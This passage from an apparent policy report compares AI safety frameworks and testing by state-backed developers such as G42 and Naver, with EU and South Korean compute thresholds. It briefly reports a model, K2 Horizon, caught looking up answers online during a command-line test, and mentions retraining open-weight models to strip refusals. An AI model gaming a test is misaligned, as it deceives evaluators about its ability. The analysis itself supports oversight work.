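The text lets signatories keep sensitive details from the public if they share them with trusted parties such as their home government. This works oddly for state-backed developers. TII, for example, would be sharing the details with its owner, whereas an American company would be sharing them with an outsider.

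### G42's framework

G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (G42, 2025). The framework sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities, biological weapons development and offensive hacking. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help a person with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that could do far more damage.

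G42 assigns each model one of four levels of deployment safeguards and one of four levels of security, based on the model's risk. The second deployment level adds real-time monitoring and filters on users' requests, and the third adds adversarial testing and a gradual release. G42 mentions open-source release only at the first security level, which is for models with no significant security risks. Anyone can download G42's Jais models, so the company presumably puts them at that level.

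G42 has been inconsistent about whether its safety framework covers autonomy risks. Its announcement describes thresholds for biological, cyber and "autonomous decision-making" risks, and its later transparency report repeats this. But G42's summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, and METR's comparison lists only biological and cyber risks as covered.

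A more serious weakness is that all four governance board members named in the announcement were G42 executives. Their leader, Andrew Jackson, was chief responsible AI officer and also chief executive of Inception, the subsidiary that builds Jais, so he would have been reviewing his own company's models. The annual outside review is the most important of G42's promises because it could compensate for this lack of independence.

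| G42's promise in February 2025 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Governance board | Named in the announcement; G42 described a committee with similar duties in October 2025 |
| Public transparency report | Published in October 2025; no 2026 edition appears to have followed |
| Key safety insights and risk assessments in that report | Describes procedures; no biological or cyber results for named models |
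| Annual external review | Still a plan in October 2025; no published review found |
| Open leaderboard for cyber, chemical and biological risks | Launched with the framework |

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a large internal safety system that the company is building. It lists 23 initiatives, from privacy rules to an incident-reporting channel, and says 92 percent of full-time staff have completed basic training. A review committee can stop a project that poses unacceptable risks. But eight months after G42 announced the framework, the top oversight body, an executive council, was only "ready to actively engage". The report gives no example of a model that G42 delayed or changed because of a risk assessment. Such an example would be much better evidence that the system works than the number of committees.

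G42 has since committed itself more firmly to open models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, calls frontier open models "essential" in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026). If G42 builds one, it will have to either show that the model belongs on the lowest security level or break its own framework.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first framework, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), less than a month after the Seoul summit. It covers loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems severely disempowering the human species, and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, and it would not deploy a system in the highest category of misuse risk.

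On 7 July 2026 Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which sorts risks by who might be harmed (users, the public or other businesses around the service) and by what they might lose (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). It drops the loss-of-control category, the quarterly tests and the example of biochemical weapons from the earlier version. In cases where the old framework ruled out deployment, the new one calls for an impact assessment before launch and more evaluation afterwards.

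Naver's reasons for the change are sensible but limited. Its services now combine several models, some from outside the company, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Edaily describes the change as a move from a single performance-based standard to one that includes context, use and impact. Naver also set up a dedicated AI safety centre in March 2026. The board's risk management committee still makes the final decision, as it did under the first framework.

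None of this explains why Naver dropped loss of control from its framework. The company may have decided that its models are too far behind for the risk to matter, but in that case it could have kept a rule for resuming the tests. The new framework also fits poorly with the fact that Naver publishes model weights, because a review of how a shopping assistant behaves on Naver's website does not cover what people do with a model they have downloaded.

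### Comparing the policies

METR identified nine elements that recur in the twelve policies. The table gives METR's count of the policies that include each element, and shows whether G42's policy and Naver's first policy include it.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | G42 | Naver, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Yes | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | No |
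| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | No |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Yes | No |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes |

G42's framework has all nine elements METR looks for, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR helped G42 write the framework and presumably suggested those elements, which makes the result less impressive. Naver's framework had five, and its 2026 version would probably have fewer because it has no explicit rule against deployment and no fixed testing interval.

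A policy can also include an element but do it poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was only 34 percent, for Anthropic, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. On the criterion of having a senior risk officer, G42 scored 25 percent because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, while the median was zero. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also advised G42 on its framework, so both comparisons come from organisations that helped to write one of the policies.

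A developer with a good safety policy may still fail to follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

### What developers report about their models

A developer can test whether a model refuses harmful requests or whether it can carry them out. State-backed developers mostly publish results from the first kind of test. LG AI Research's report on the first K-EXAONE model gives scores for resisting "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and for safety questions specific to South Korea. MBZUAI's report on K2 Think covers refusals, jailbreaks and data protection. Sarvam says it trained its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models on standard and India-specific risks.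 The safety scores for Jais 2 are of much the same kind.

Refusal tests are useful for a chatbot that the developer runs itself. They offer much less assurance about an open-weight model, because a user can retrain it to stop refusing, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1's political restrictions. The risk then depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. To measure this, a developer has to remove the safeguards itself, give the model suitable tools and test how far it gets with a simulated attack or a difficult laboratory protocol.

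The K2 Horizon team checked for cheating on a command-line test and caught the model looking up answers online. This result is somewhat relevant to autonomy, but the check does not measure whether the model could break into a network.

Mistral planned the clearest outside testing, in the three weeks or so before it released the weights of Large 4. It has an F for safety and no published framework, but its testing plan was more concrete than that of G42, whose framework has all nine elements, so a policy is evidently a poor guide to what a developer does with a particular model.

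### Binding rules and their thresholds

The European Union and South Korea have laws that impose extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The other governments rely mainly on guidance.

| Place | Main approach | Compute threshold | State-backed models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | 10²⁵ FLOP | Mistral Large 4, probably |
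| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | None so far |
| Japan | Law promoting AI, without fines | None | – |
| India | Guidelines and existing laws | None | – |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles | None | – |

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that developers using the code must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear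 weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These developers also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory of the code. Training Large 4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would exceed the threshold even if the true figure were somewhat lower. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office the kind of framework it has not published. Training the larger Apertus model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

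South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree set the threshold for safety duties ten times higher than the EU's. Developers of models above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for handling incidents. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000).

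Teams in the national contest are unlikely to reach that threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, one team's 1,000 B200 chips would need this long:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1,000 chips × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations per second) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.6 years

The 10,000 chips planned for the frontier programme would reach the threshold for the law's safety duties in a little over four months, or sooner if they deliver the speedup Nvidia advertises. Those duties may therefore first apply to a Korean model that the government has paid for.

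The threshold already looks too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. A Korean developer that trained as efficiently could build a very capable model without triggering the duties. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to write, but it would not go out of date every time training methods improved.

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies but not fine them. India's 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. In the UAE, G42 says its practices follow national ethics principles on matters such as fairness, transparency and safety. Saudi Arabia's principles come from SDAIA, the authority that developed the first ALLaM model.

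### What the safety institutes have tested

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test models. Britain's institute has gone furthest in testing other countries' models. Its results for China's Kimi K3 showed other governments how well an open-weight model could attack a network.

The Asian institutes seem to have published more guidance than test results for named domestic models. The Japan AISI guide lists what evaluators should look for, including toxic output, misinformation, unfairness and high-risk uses. Developers can follow it, but it does not report how PLaMo performs. Naver says it works with the South Korean institute but gives no test results. India's institute is a network of universities and other partners, and much of its early work concerns bias, deepfakes and similar problems.

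The institutes have also tested models jointly, in a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Japan that compared Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, so an English-language safety score is a poor guide to a model whose main users speak Tamil or Arabic. State-backed developers could contribute a lot to safety in other languages, since they have native speakers and local data that an American company may lack.

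### Whether weaker models need less testing

Developers whose models trail the frontier have a good argument for testing less. If anyone can already download a stronger Chinese model, a weaker Emirati or Korean one gives criminals little new capability. Full testing for biological risks also requires scarce experts, and a small team might reasonably spend its money on making its chatbot safer for ordinary users instead.

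METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, accepts part of this argument. A developer starts with benchmarks that take few resources to run, covering general ability and knowledge relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. It can stop there if the model scores clearly below the best models of early 2024 and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the developer moves to full tests, which it repeats every six months and whenever a new model uses four times as much effective compute.

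The first Apertus would probably have passed the general part of this screen. It scored 69.6 percent on the knowledge test MMLU and 30.8 percent on competition mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 85.7 and 76.6. The newest Korean and Emirati models would almost certainly not pass. Upstage's Solar Pro 4, for example, outscored o3, from April 2025, on one version of the Intelligence Index. The Korean and Emirati teams should therefore be running the full tests, even under a template written for developers who are behind.

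Models a year or so behind the most advanced ones may also pose serious risks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help in making them. A team that reaches the same level in 2026 and publishes the weights has no such safeguards, and it cannot recall the model if later research shows that the worry was justified. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in regulation.

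The comparison with Chinese models is also unreliable for specialised models. South Korea plans to train its national model further on cybersecurity data, and a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The South Korean model could become better at hacking than Kimi K3 while still scoring well below it on general benchmarks.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to cyber tests. At the British figure of about £65 per simulated attack, a hundred attempts would cost around £6,500, plus staff and the test network. Biological tests cost more, but a developer can start with written questions and bring in experts only if the model does well.

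Deciding who acts on a bad result is harder. The Korean science ministry lends developers chips, judges their models and oversees the AI Basic Act, and the government will soon own shares in the frontier programme. If that programme's model proved dangerous, the ministry would have to delay a model on which the state had spent trillions of won. Abu Dhabi would face the same choice over a model from its own university.

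One advantage of sponsorship is that a government can demand tests without waiting for a new law. The Korean ministry could withhold a team's next batch of chips until the team submits results from biological and cyber tests, and Abu Dhabi could attach the same condition to MBZUAI's funding. To address the conflict of interest, both governments could ask another country's safety institute to run the tests before anyone publishes the weights, and agree in advance to publish the findings.
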